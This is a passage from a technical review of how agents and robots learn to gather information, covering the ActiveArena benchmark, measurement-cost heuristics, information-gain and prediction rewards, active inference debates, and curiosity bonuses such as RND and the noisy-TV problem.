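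Even when discounting doesn't change which action is best, it can weaken the learning signal. Ni and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Reading the sign adds 0.5 to the expected reward at the end of the maze, but from the first step of a 250-step episode that gain is worth only about 0.04. Stepping back is still the best move because it carries no penalty, but the agent has a very faint signal to learn it from. This may be part of why the agents failed.

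### ActiveArena

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveArena*, built a large set of tasks in which a robot has to find information and remember it. A simulated humanoid with two arms stands at the centre of a 180-degree fan-shaped table, sometimes with a second level above it. The robot's camera shows only part of the table at a time, so the robot has to turn its torso and tilt its head to see the rest.

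Every task meets four requirements:

- The robot cannot tell from its first view what it should do.
- It can get the missing information by searching or by handling objects.
- What it has seen still matters after it looks away.
- New information has to affect what it does next.

In the simplest of the 35 tasks, the robot finds a single object, such as a bell, and acts on it. In one of the harder ones, it picks up a can, turns it round to read the production date, works out whether the can has expired and puts it in the matching area. Others require up to nine rounds of looking and acting.

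The robots learned by imitating 100 demonstrations of each task, nearly 11 hours of video in total. They received no reward, and looking carried no penalty. The researchers tested each robot in 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar scenes per task. The unfamiliar scenes had new backgrounds and lighting and much denser clutter, which could include objects the robot had learned to look for in other tasks.

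| Version of the robot's control system | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| Without information about its own joints | 50.9% | 16.9% |
| Saving images only when it predicts a new stage of the task | 28.1% | 16.0% |
| Without memory | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| Without control of its viewpoint | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row confirms that the tasks require looking. In more than 96% of that version's failures, it never saw all the relevant objects. The same was true of only 2.3% of the best version's failures in familiar scenes and 3.2% in unfamiliar ones. In another 6% to 7% of its failures, the best version had seen all the relevant objects at some point but no longer had them all in view at the end. In the remaining 90% or so, it had them all in view but made the wrong decision or handled an object badly.

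That breakdown probably understates how often the robot failed to look properly. The researchers count an object as visible when at least 40% of its projected area is in view and unobstructed, so a can could count as seen even if the robot never turned it round to read the date. On the five tasks that require this kind of handling, the best version succeeded 31.6% of the time in familiar scenes and 27.2% in unfamiliar ones.

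How the robot chose what to remember mattered more than how much it could store. The best version saved an image every 16 steps and kept the latest 12. Versions that saved an image when they predicted a new stage of the task, or when the robot's movement changed, did worse. A mistimed prediction could miss an informative view, and small jitters could fill the memory with useless ones. A separate planner that picked which images to keep came close to the best version, with 61.0% and 45.5%, and cut peak memory use on the training hardware by 46%.

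A robot without memory may keep looking for something it has already found. π0.5, a widely used robot control model, kept checking the colour hidden on the back of a block and never placed the block on the matching pad. π0.5 averaged 24% on eight tasks with a physical robot, and the best ActiveArena version averaged 56%.

None of the four requirements sets a deadline for looking, so ActiveArena tests whether a robot looks when it must, but not whether it looks early. A designer who wants early looking would have to add a deadline after which the information no longer helps.

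### Searching or remembering where things usually are

A robot may find things because it has learned to search, or because it has learned where they tend to be. In *LTM* (2026), a robot had to move a given number of objects out of a box. It succeeded 82.5% of the time with memory and 11% without. The robot without memory had learned what the scene usually looked like and was not keeping count, so it tended to keep going until the box held about as many objects as it had on average in the training data.

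*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found the same kind of shortcut with positions. When the researchers moved an object, robot arms in simulation reached for where it had been in training. Success fell to zero when they moved it more than 0.2 units, for both π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and another model, OpenVLA. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) calls this a "Memory Trap" and gave the robot explicit spatial cues, which raised success by 17 to 26 percentage points.

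However, models don't always take the shortcut. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), π0 succeeded at cleaning dishes 87% of the time in the arrangement it had trained on and 85% of the time when the objects' positions varied at random. A smaller model, ACT, dropped from 22% to 3% on a different task, opening a zipped bag. π0's behaviour probably depends on the task and on how much the positions varied in its training data, since it failed in one study but not in the other.

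ActiveArena varies the positions of objects in both kinds of test scene, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one spot. But the familiar and unfamiliar scenes use the same table and the same rules for placing objects on it, so a robot that had learned to sweep its camera across the fan in a fixed pattern might do well in both. Bajcsy and colleagues would not count a fixed scan as active perception. The physical tests don't rule out such a scan, because they moved the target by no more than 5 cm in each direction and the basket by no more than 10 cm.

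A stronger test would put objects in places that were always empty during training, or change the shape of the workspace. It would also include some trials where the target is visible from the start. A robot that has learned to search for missing information should skip the search in those trials, while one that has learned a routine will probably search anyway.

### Paying for measurements

The agents on the ice faced an explicit price. At each step, an agent in that experiment chooses a move and decides whether to pay c to learn exactly where the move takes it. If it doesn't pay, it has only its belief to go on. Krale and colleagues define the measuring value of a move as

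−c + γ Σₛ b′(s) × [maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b)]

Here b′(s) is the chance that the move takes the agent to state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a there. The action a_b is the best single choice for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. The bracket is what the agent would gain in state s by knowing where it was. The agent should measure if the whole expression is at least zero. Suppose there are two possible states, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each has a different correct action. The correct action earns 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. The agent expects 0.8 without measuring and 1 − c if it measures, so it should measure if c is at most 0.2.

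Choosing the move is hard because the best move depends on what the agent will know later, which depends on what it will choose to measure. An exact solution therefore has to plan over every belief the agent might hold. The act-then-measure heuristic avoids this by choosing the move as if all uncertainty about the state will vanish at the next step. This choice requires only the solution to a fully visible version of the task, which is much easier to compute. The agent then decides whether to measure, this time taking the uncertainty into account. On larger grids, the researchers could run their own methods, but a competing method that relied on a general-purpose planner took too long to produce results.

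Krale and colleagues proved that the heuristic never loses more than Σₜ γᵗc, the total discounted penalty for measuring at every step. This holds because the heuristic does at least as well as an agent that measures at every step and follows the solution to the fully visible problem. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no time limit, the heuristic can lose at most 20 times the penalty for one measurement.

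The loss can be that large when one route needs constant measuring and another needs none, but the first would be very slightly better for an agent that always knew where it was. The delivery robot might have to choose between an open street and a marginally shorter alley full of blind corners. If it plans as though it will know what is behind each corner, it will take the alley and then incur a penalty for looking around every one. For the same reason, it would never take a wider path just to see more. The heuristic suits a sensor that the agent can switch on anywhere, but not a task where it has to move to get a better view.

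In a small test game, measuring was worthwhile up to a penalty of 0.16. At a penalty of 0.05, the better of the two act-then-measure methods measured 1.3 times per game and scored 0.94, while an older method never measured and scored 0.82. When the penalty was only a little below 0.16, every method gave up measuring too soon. The older method gave up measuring whatever the penalty, because of a flaw in how it learned. It used the same outcome to update the value of each move with and without a measurement, then subtracted the penalty from the measured version, which therefore always came out worse. If an agent never measures, its designer should check the training algorithm as well as the task.

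Pessimism can also discourage looking. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that knows only a range for each probability and plans for the worst case. If the agent is certain to end up in a bad state in that worst case, a measurement seems to add no information, so it doesn't take one. A delivery robot that assumes a cyclist is behind every wall will likewise crawl past without checking. The paper's remedy, measurement leniency, keeps the worst-case plan for moves but lets the agent take extra measurements when a less pessimistic model would justify them. The loss from these extra measurements has a known limit.

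### Looks that do harm

Some looks carry a risk that a fixed penalty describes poorly. To see round a parked van, the delivery robot may have to edge into the road, where a cyclist could hit it. If a look carries a time penalty of 1 and would avert a 5% chance of losing 100, it is worth taking only if its own chance of causing a loss of 100 is below 4%. The danger is immediate and the benefit comes later, so discounting lowers this limit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 15 steps between the look and the loss it averts, the limit falls to about 1.3%.

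Other observations can harm what they measure. Gao and colleagues studied an app that encourages people to walk more. Each day it can send a walking suggestion, and it can also send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active. The answers help the app decide when to send suggestions, but too many surveys make users less engaged, which makes the suggestions less effective. The researchers divide the advantage of measuring into an immediate effect and a delayed effect. The immediate effect comes from making the current decision with better information, and it is never negative. The delayed effect is the difference that measuring makes to later states, and it can be negative enough to outweigh the immediate effect.

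The test used 42 simulated users based on real participants. When surveys did no harm, asking every day worked best. When surveys did some harm and the answers hardly affected which suggestions were useful, never asking was better. When the harm was small and the answers mattered more, an agent that learned when to ask did significantly better than either fixed rule. Never asking did much worse when the researchers removed a clue that was available without a survey, which was how much users walked unprompted.

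An act-then-measure agent that assigned a fixed penalty to each survey generally did worse. It also had to sort continuous quantities into coarse categories, so it's unclear how much the fixed penalty contributed. There is still a strong case for modelling the harm directly, because one more survey may drive away a tired user but matters little to an enthusiastic one. In a simulator, the designer can let each look drain the battery, annoy the user or put the robot in the cyclist's path, and the agent will learn from the consequences how much harm looking does.

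This works only if the harm eventually lowers the agent's own reward. The walking app loses reward when it annoys its users, but a delivery robot loses none when it points its camera through somebody's window, so the designer has to penalize or forbid that look.

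## Rewarding agents for information the task needs

Once a designer has built a task in which looking early improves the outcome, rewarding the agent for completing the task can in principle be enough to teach it to look early. The best policy for a partially observable task already includes the right amount of looking, because the value of each look comes from the decisions it improves. In the Tiger problem with a deadline, the agent gets no points for knowing where the tiger is, but it scores far higher by listening five times than by not listening at all.

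But an agent may never learn the best policy. The transformers that Ni and colleagues trained did not learn to step back and read the sign, because the benefit arrived about 250 steps later. A designer can add an immediate reward when the agent becomes more certain or correctly guesses the hidden fact. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) divides the value of an agent's situation into the value of its information and the value of the opportunities open to it. Extra rewards that track these values help an agent explore, while those that don't hinder it.

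### Paying for certainty

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. For a belief b, the entropy in bits is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

It is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The expected information gain from an action a is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

IG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

Here b′ is the belief after the next observation, and E averages over every observation the agent might make. In the Tiger problem, each listen gains less than the one before.

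| Listens | Chance of the right door | Average entropy left | Gain from the latest listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bits | – |
| 1 | 85% | 0.61 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 2 | 85% | 0.40 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 93.9% | 0.26 bits | 0.14 bits |

An agent that thinks only one step ahead would stop after the first listen. A bonus for information gain still rewards a second listen, because the agent will probably hear the same side again and become 97% sure. The bonus can therefore get such an agent to the third listen, which does improve its choice.

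The designer has to decide how many points to award per bit of information. If the agent picks a fixed number of listens in advance, five remains the best number until the bonus passes about 6 points per bit, and seven is then best until about 44. The bonus distorts the agent's choice so little because there is only one bit to learn, and five listens already yield 0.88 of it.

A bonus for information gain does little to make the agent seek information early, however. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, point out that the gains over an episode add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. Without discounting, an agent that settles a one-bit question after one step earns the same bonus as an agent that settles it after nine. If the designer instead deducts the remaining entropy from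 the reward at every step, the early agent loses 1 in total and the late one loses 9. This deduction better encourages seeking information early, but it also gives the agent a reason to end the episode quickly.

### Paying for correct guesses

An agent needs a belief to calculate entropy, and the exact belief may be impossible to compute in a busy street. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) showed in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* that rewarding the agent for correctly guessing the hidden fact has a similar effect to rewarding it for reducing entropy.

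Suppose p is the agent's belief that the prize is behind the left door. Negative entropy plotted against p is a U-shaped curve, lowest at 50% and highest at both ends. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the agent's expected reward is p for guessing left and 1 − p for guessing right. Plotting the higher of the two at each p gives a V, which is the expected reward of an agent that always makes the better guess. Shifting the V down by the right constant makes each arm touch the U at one point and lie below it everywhere else. The constant doesn't affect the agent's choices because it is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that seeks correct guesses therefore also tends to reduce its entropy, without ever having to compute a belief.

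The V only roughly approximates the U. Satsangi and colleagues proved that, with n possible answers and entropy in natural logarithms, the gap between them is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. For two doors, this bound is 0.31 and the maximum entropy is 0.69. For 2,500 possible positions, the bound is 6.8 and the maximum entropy is 7.8, so the bound guarantees very little about how closely the V matches the U.

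The V also doesn't reward progress that leaves the guess unchanged, such as the second listen in the Tiger problem. Letting the agent abstain can fix this. Suppose a correct guess scores 1, a wrong one scores −9, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is then worthwhile only above 90% certainty. After one listen the agent would abstain, so a second listen raises its expected score from 0 to 0.52. Satsangi and colleagues show that adding more options of this kind brings the straight lines as close to the curve as the designer likes. Unequal penalties also suit the delivery robot, because overlooking a cyclist is much worse than imagining one.

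A deep anticipatory network combines one network that chooses where to look with another that predicts the hidden fact. The predicting network learns from the true answers, which are privileged information, and the choosing network receives a reward of 1 whenever the prediction is right. In a test on recordings from a shopping mall, the system could use one of ten cameras at a time to locate a person on a grid of 2,500 cells. It did better than a system that picked cameras at random and one that was rewarded only for pointing a camera at the person. A tracker that maintained an approximate belief with 1,500 samples scored less than half as much as the deep anticipatory network.

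In another test, the agent uncovered an image of a handwritten digit piece by piece and made 12 guesses at what it was. When the researchers rewarded every correct guess, the agent averaged more than 10, so it usually recognised the digit after a piece or two. An agent rewarded only for its last guess learned more slowly and did particularly badly on its early guesses. Rewarding an agent throughout the episode is therefore the safer choice when it has to know something before a deadline.

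### Learning where to touch

Each touch reveals only a small patch of an object, so an agent that has to recognise things by touch must choose its contacts well. Schneider, de Farias and colleagues (2025), in *APPLE*, trained simulated agents to do this with a prediction reward. Their method, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes a touch reading and notes the position of its sensor.
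2. A transformer combines these with everything the agent has felt so far in the episode.
3. The agent guesses the answer, such as which digit it is touching, and chooses where to move the sensor next.
4. The training program compares the guess with the truth and subtracts the error from the reward.

The error trains both the agent's guesses and its movements. Supervised learning improves the guesses, and reinforcement learning makes movements that lead to good guesses more likely. When the program reuses old episodes, it recalculates the errors with the latest version of the guesser, because an agent that has learned to interpret a touch can make a better guess from it.

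The researchers tested two versions with different reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and CrossQ. They compared these with an agent that moved at random but learned to interpret what it felt.

| Task | Random movement | SAC version | CrossQ version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a circle from a square through a small window | 68% correct | 97% | 96% |
| Recognise a digit by touch | 74% correct | 87% | 89% |
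| Estimate a digit's volume by touch | 1.07 cm³ error | 0.99 cm³ | 1.05 cm³ |
| Locate a wrench by touch | Much larger error than CrossQ | Much larger error than CrossQ | 1.9 cm and 13° error |

In the wrench task, the CrossQ version learned to circle the workspace until it hit the handle and then slide along it to find out which way the wrench pointed. Choosing the touches helped much less in the volume task, where random movement did nearly as well. Random movement also approached 100% on an older benchmark in which agents identify four objects. The benchmark has only 1,681 different readings per object, so an agent can memorise them all and succeed after a few touches anywhere, and a high score doesn't show whether it has learned to choose where to touch.

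Schneider and colleagues chose tasks whose only goal is to perceive something. Their agent never has to pick up the wrench, so it never has to decide when it knows enough to act. The derivation also assumes that the agent's guesses don't affect what happens next, whereas a delivery robot that guesses "empty" will drive on. The researchers ran all their tests in simulation, and they expect the training needed, 10 million steps for the wrench, to be an obstacle on a physical robot.

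### Learning how a system responds

A robot may also need to find out how something behaves, such as how well its brakes grip today. Researchers usually base the reward for this kind of learning on mutual information, which is the entropy of one quantity minus its entropy once another is known. Until recently, they derived a separate formula for each kind of model. In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a single formula that applies to all of these models.

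It uses directed information, a measure that respects the order of events: an observation can change later beliefs but not earlier ones. At each step, the agent earns the difference between two entropies:

h(next observation | past observations and controls) − h(next observation | current observation, control and unknown constants)

The first entropy measures how unsure the agent is about what it will see next. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the constants that govern the system, such as the grip of its brakes. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the uncertainty that learning the constants would remove, so the agent gets no reward for watching random noise.

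The formula works with physics equations, Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting unknown curves) and neural networks, and with any method of updating the belief. Palafox and colleagues proved that it reduces to the usual mutual-information reward when the agent sees the full state, has a bell-shaped belief, treats that belief as fixed while it plans, and approximates the effect of the constants with a straight line.

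For Klenske and Hennig's one-line system, where the controller doesn't know the strength of its own controls, the special case gives a reward per step of

½ ln(1 + u²σ² ÷ Q)

Here u is the control, σ² the variance of the estimate and Q the variance of the noise. A control with u²σ² equal to 3Q earns a reward of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and cuts the estimate's variance to a quarter of its previous value. A control of zero earns no reward, so the reward counteracts the turn-off phenomenon, in which an unsure controller stays idle and never learns.

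Palafox and colleagues added this reward, multiplied by a weight, to the task's objective. They tried it on a simple moving robot, a pendulum and two chases in which the evader had to learn how its pursuer made decisions. In all four, increasing the weight gave more accurate estimates of the constants and better predictions of movements the agent had never seen. But every experiment used the special case, so the general formula remains untested. The results also measure how well the agent learned, not whether it performed the task better.

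### Whether an agent needs an information goal

Some researchers think that agents need no separate reward for gathering information. In *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues (2026) base their argument on the glass knifefish, which senses nearby objects with a weak electric field and tries to stay inside a moving shelter. The fish swims back and forth more in the dark, when it has less sensory information. A common explanation is that it moves to gain information.

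Lamperski and colleagues offer a simpler one. Like many biological sensors, the fish's electric sense responds to change and ignores whatever stays constant. In their model, the sensor's output is

y = γ(x) × v

where x is the fish's position, v its velocity and γ(x) how sharply the signal changes with position. When the fish is still, v is zero and so is the output, wherever the fish happens to be. They report a proof that no controller can hold this system steady at a fixed point, but that a controller can keep it stable around a moving path. The fish has to keep moving just to stay roughly where it wants to be, and the objective contains no term for information.

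They also compare the fish to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler cares only about money, but every near-optimal strategy uses some plays to find out which machine pays best. In simulations of the fish, a controller that made exploratory movements only when its uncertainty passed a threshold tracked the target better and with less effort than one that explored all the time. That controller still monitors its uncertainty, so the argument is about what the objective should include, not whether an agent should monitor what it doesn't know.

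Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts information into the objective explicitly. An agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write as

G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))]

The distribution p̃ gives high probability to the observations o that the agent prefers, so the first term is low when the agent expects those observations. D measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief q about the hidden state s, and its average is the expected information gain. Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, add a similar term for what the agent learns about its model of the world. Supporters see the formula as a principled union of two older theories. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), these are Bayesian decision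 theory, which aims at good outcomes, and the theory of designing informative experiments.

Critics object to how supporters derive the formula. Active inference starts from the principle that organisms minimise free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their observations are. Its supporters argued that organisms must therefore minimise the free energy they expect in the future, and that curiosity follows from this. When Millidge and colleagues extended the original formula into the future in what they consider the natural way, the information term came out with the opposite sign, so an agent minimising the result would learn as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy, so they conclude that the curiosity was built into the formula and doesn't follow from the principle. They don't dispute that the curiosity is useful, and their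 alternative objective has the same information term.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, answer that ordinary free energy does yield the formula if the agent's model includes extra assumptions they call epistemic priors. A single calculation can then handle both perception and planning. But they choose the priors to make the information term appear, which leaves open why an agent should have those priors.

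Their experiments help more in deciding when to use an information term. In a T-shaped maze, a cue off the direct route shows which arm holds the reward. Planners without the term never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time, while planners with it always visited the cue and always succeeded. But visiting the cue doubles the chance of reward, so the planners without the term would also have visited it if they had planned to use what they learned there to choose an arm.

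In a second maze, which had random movements and a safe option worth a third of the prize, a standard active-inference planner visited the cue in only 66% of trials despite its information term. It undervalued the cue because it compared fixed sequences of moves, ignoring that it could react to what it learned. Two planners that accounted for this visited the cue every time. In a third task, where the agent came across a key and a door as it moved around, planners with and without the information term both succeeded 89% of the time. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When the hidden state matters, standard active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, while a version that plans for its own future beliefs can do so over longer periods.

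The term can also do harm. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies agents that learn how a world works over many episodes. After N tries of an action, the error in an agent's estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information from another try, and so the bonus for it, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Between the hundredth try and the ten-thousandth, the error falls tenfold and the bonus falls a hundredfold. An agent that has bad luck early on can abandon the best action for good because the bonus is too small to make it try again.

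Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this. But Kandemir and Çelikok found that if the agent's goal never changes, even the corrected bonus has no better guarantee than one based on uncertainty about the reward itself. The corrected bonus does better when somebody picks new goals in response to what the agent has done, because what the agent has learned isn't tied to one goal.

Lamperski and colleagues accept that both views could be true of the same animal. For a robot with one fixed job, the evidence supports treating an information term as an aid for agents that learn slowly or plan too few steps ahead. The case for including the term is stronger when the robot's jobs will change.

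### Irrelevant facts and endless looking

A bonus for certainty about everything can give the largest rewards for learning facts that don't matter. If the delivery robot believes there is a 10% chance of a cyclist in the side street, its uncertainty about the cyclist is 0.47 bits. If a parked car behind the wall could be any of 16 equally likely colours, the robot's uncertainty about the colour is 4 bits. The robot would get more than eight times as much reward for learning the car's colour as for learning whether there is a cyclist it could hit. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that an agent rewarded for learning which observations its world produces can keep choosing a worse action because that action produces more varied observations. Bonuses for novelty or surprise carry a similar risk.

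The remedy is to reward agents only for information the task depends on. Satsangi and colleagues do this by naming a target, such as a person's position, and rewarding only guesses about that target. The designer then has to think of everything relevant, because a robot rewarded only for detecting cyclists gets no extra reward for noticing a child on foot.

A bonus for learning a relevant fact can keep an agent from acting if the fact keeps changing. Cyclists come and go, so a robot that stays at the corner can keep earning a bonus for finding out whether the street is empty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total of a steady bonus is 100 times the bonus per step. If delivering the parcel earns 10 and ends the episode, the robot earns more reward by watching the street forever whenever the bonus, minus any penalties, is above 0.1 per step.

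A designer can prevent this by paying for changes in a score, called a potential. If the potential Φ is minus the entropy times a weight, the agent receives

γΦ(b′) − Φ(b)

at each step, with Φ set to zero when the episode ends. The agent earns something when it becomes more certain and loses it again when it becomes less certain. When the episode ends, it also receives a payment for any uncertainty that remains. The discounted total is therefore always −Φ of the starting belief, whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. *BAMDP Shaping* extends this method to everything an agent learns during training. The method can help an agent discover a worthwhile look sooner, but it can't make up for a task reward that puts too low a price on crashes.

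### Confidence without accuracy

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for being certain, whether or not it is right. If the agent in the Tiger problem wrongly believes that each listen is 99% accurate instead of 85%, its entropy after one listen falls to 0.08 bits, and it receives a bonus of 0.92 bits instead of 0.39 for the same information. If training can change how the agent forms its beliefs, it can raise the reward simply by making the agent overconfident.

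Hu and colleagues faced this problem with a language model that searches for documents before answering questions. If the model considers two answers equally likely and a misleading document makes it 90% sure of the wrong one, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so a bonus for reducing entropy would reward the search. They instead reward the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, along with a correct final answer. Here that probability falls from 50% to 10%, so the search receives a penalty of 2.3 bits. Their system beat strong search-based models by up to 5.4% on average, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from avoiding false confidence.

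Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that the best solution under such a reward puts all the model's probability on a single correct response, unless something in training preserves variety. The model learns to answer as if it were certain, and this can carry over to questions it gets wrong. The paper's remedy is a separate reward for calibration, or how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

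One such reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An agent that is right 85% of the time has an average penalty of 0.128 if it reports 85%, and 0.147 if it reports 99%. It minimizes its average penalty by reporting its true chance of being right. A plain prediction reward doesn't encourage this because it depends only on the guess.

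Calibration alone isn't enough. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a language-model agent with four rewards based on the Brier score. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to its actual success rate of 5.7% per step. Much of that improvement came from learning that it usually failed. Similarly, a delivery robot that reports a 10% chance of a cyclist at every corner is perfectly calibrated if there are cyclists at a tenth of the corners, but its reports don't show which corners it needs to check.

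The paper therefore also tested whether the agent was more confident when it was going to succeed. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, its success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the reward. A control agent, trained only to state its confidence in the right format, did not improve on this measure.

*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts attempts by whether the agent expected to succeed and whether it did, and treats overconfident failure as the most serious combination. An overconfident agent has no reason to look for more information, while an underconfident one may waste time on an unnecessary look. The delivery robot's designer should separately count the corners where the robot was confident that the street was empty but somebody was there, because if most streets are empty, an average over all of them can hide these cases.

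## Curiosity bonuses and surprise penalties

To reward an agent for task-relevant information, a designer has to know in advance which facts matter. A curiosity bonus avoids this by rewarding whatever is new, hard to predict or informative:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the curiosity bonus counts. Researchers developed these bonuses for tasks whose own rewards are too rare to learn from, such as a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. Others have tried the reverse, penalizing surprise. Either may help a delivery robot during training, but the robot also has to look round corners after training, when it no longer receives a bonus.

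### Rewarding prediction errors

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for reaching places where its predictions fail, since it may still have something to learn there. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted the idea to agents that see images. Predicting every pixel is hopeless when, for example, leaves are moving in a breeze, and the leaves don't matter to the agent anyway. Their method predicts a summary of each image instead:

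1. An encoder network turns the images before and after an action into two lists of numbers, called features.
2. A second network guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Its errors train the encoder, which learns to keep whatever the agent's actions change.
3. A third network predicts the new features from the old ones and the action.
4. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

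If φ(s′) stands for the new features, φ̂(s′) for the prediction and η for a scaling factor, the bonus is

(η ÷ 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

In a nine-room maze from the game Doom, agents received a reward only for reaching a goal about 270 steps away. An agent without a curiosity bonus never learned to reach it, while an agent with the bonus learned to reach it every time, even when white noise covered 40% of its view.

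The filter that removes the noise could also hide a cyclist from the delivery robot. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver. But the encoder learns only to identify the agent's actions, and a cyclist's movements help little with that. Burda, Edwards and colleagues acknowledge in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that such features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

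### Rewarding unfamiliar images

A prediction can fail because the agent has seen too few similar examples, because the outcome is random, or because the model lacks information it needs. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted a bonus that responds only to the first of these. Random network distillation (RND) gives a target network random settings that never change, and trains a second network to copy the target's output on the images the agent sees. For an image x, the bonus is

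‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the copy. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so nothing about the copying task is random. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 4,753 for the average human. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what came next scored only 400. It moved back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would land on.

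The RND bonus often peaked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, and it did not make the agent cautious. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept putting itself in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous positions stayed unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. A delivery robot with the same bonus might earn extra reward for near misses.

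The bonus also didn't teach the agent to plan far ahead. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. To finish, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. It rarely stumbled on this strategy. Performance on the game as a whole improved greatly when the researchers gave distant task rewards more weight by raising their discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. Doing the same for the bonus made performance worse.

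Later methods refined the idea. In 2022, *BYOL-Explore* outperformed RND and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten hardest Atari exploration games. It uses one prediction error to train both its world model and its curious policy. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks of RND: it needs a suitable random target, and its bonus disappears as the copy improves. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a bell curve instead of fixing it, to make the bonus more consistent.

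### The noisy television

Anything that stays unpredictable can trap an agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors. The standard example is a television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested this in their large-scale study by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Curious agents then learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

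One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where they disagree. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) presented in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, uses five small networks to predict the features of the next image. If μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ the average prediction and K the number of networks, the bonus is

D = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² ÷ (K − 1)

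The networks start with different settings and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations and converge as they learn. The agent can calculate a prediction error only after it reaches a situation, but it can calculate the networks' disagreement beforehand and use it to plan a route to somewhere informative.

Another remedy, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The bonus is

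expected log error before the update − log error after it

The bonus uses the expected earlier error because a single sampled error can make progress look negative even when the model has learned something.

A television with one pixel shows how the three bonuses differ. Suppose the pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in each frame, and each model predicts the average of the frames it has seen. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which still has a squared error of 0.25 on every frame. If each model in an ensemble sees its own random sample of n frames, the average disagreement is 0.25 ÷ n. Learning progress, measured here as the fall in expected squared error after one more frame, is 0.25 ÷ (n(n + 1)).

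| Frames seen | Prediction-error bonus | Disagreement bonus | Learning-progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.00025 | 0.00000025 |
| Total over the first 1,000 | About 252 | About 1.9 | About 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep collecting about 0.25 per frame forever, but one rewarded for disagreement or learning progress soon has more to gain by leaving.

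Pure random noise is harder for an agent to escape. Hou and colleagues tested several bonuses on a simulated car in a valley, giving the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

| Bonus | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
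| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
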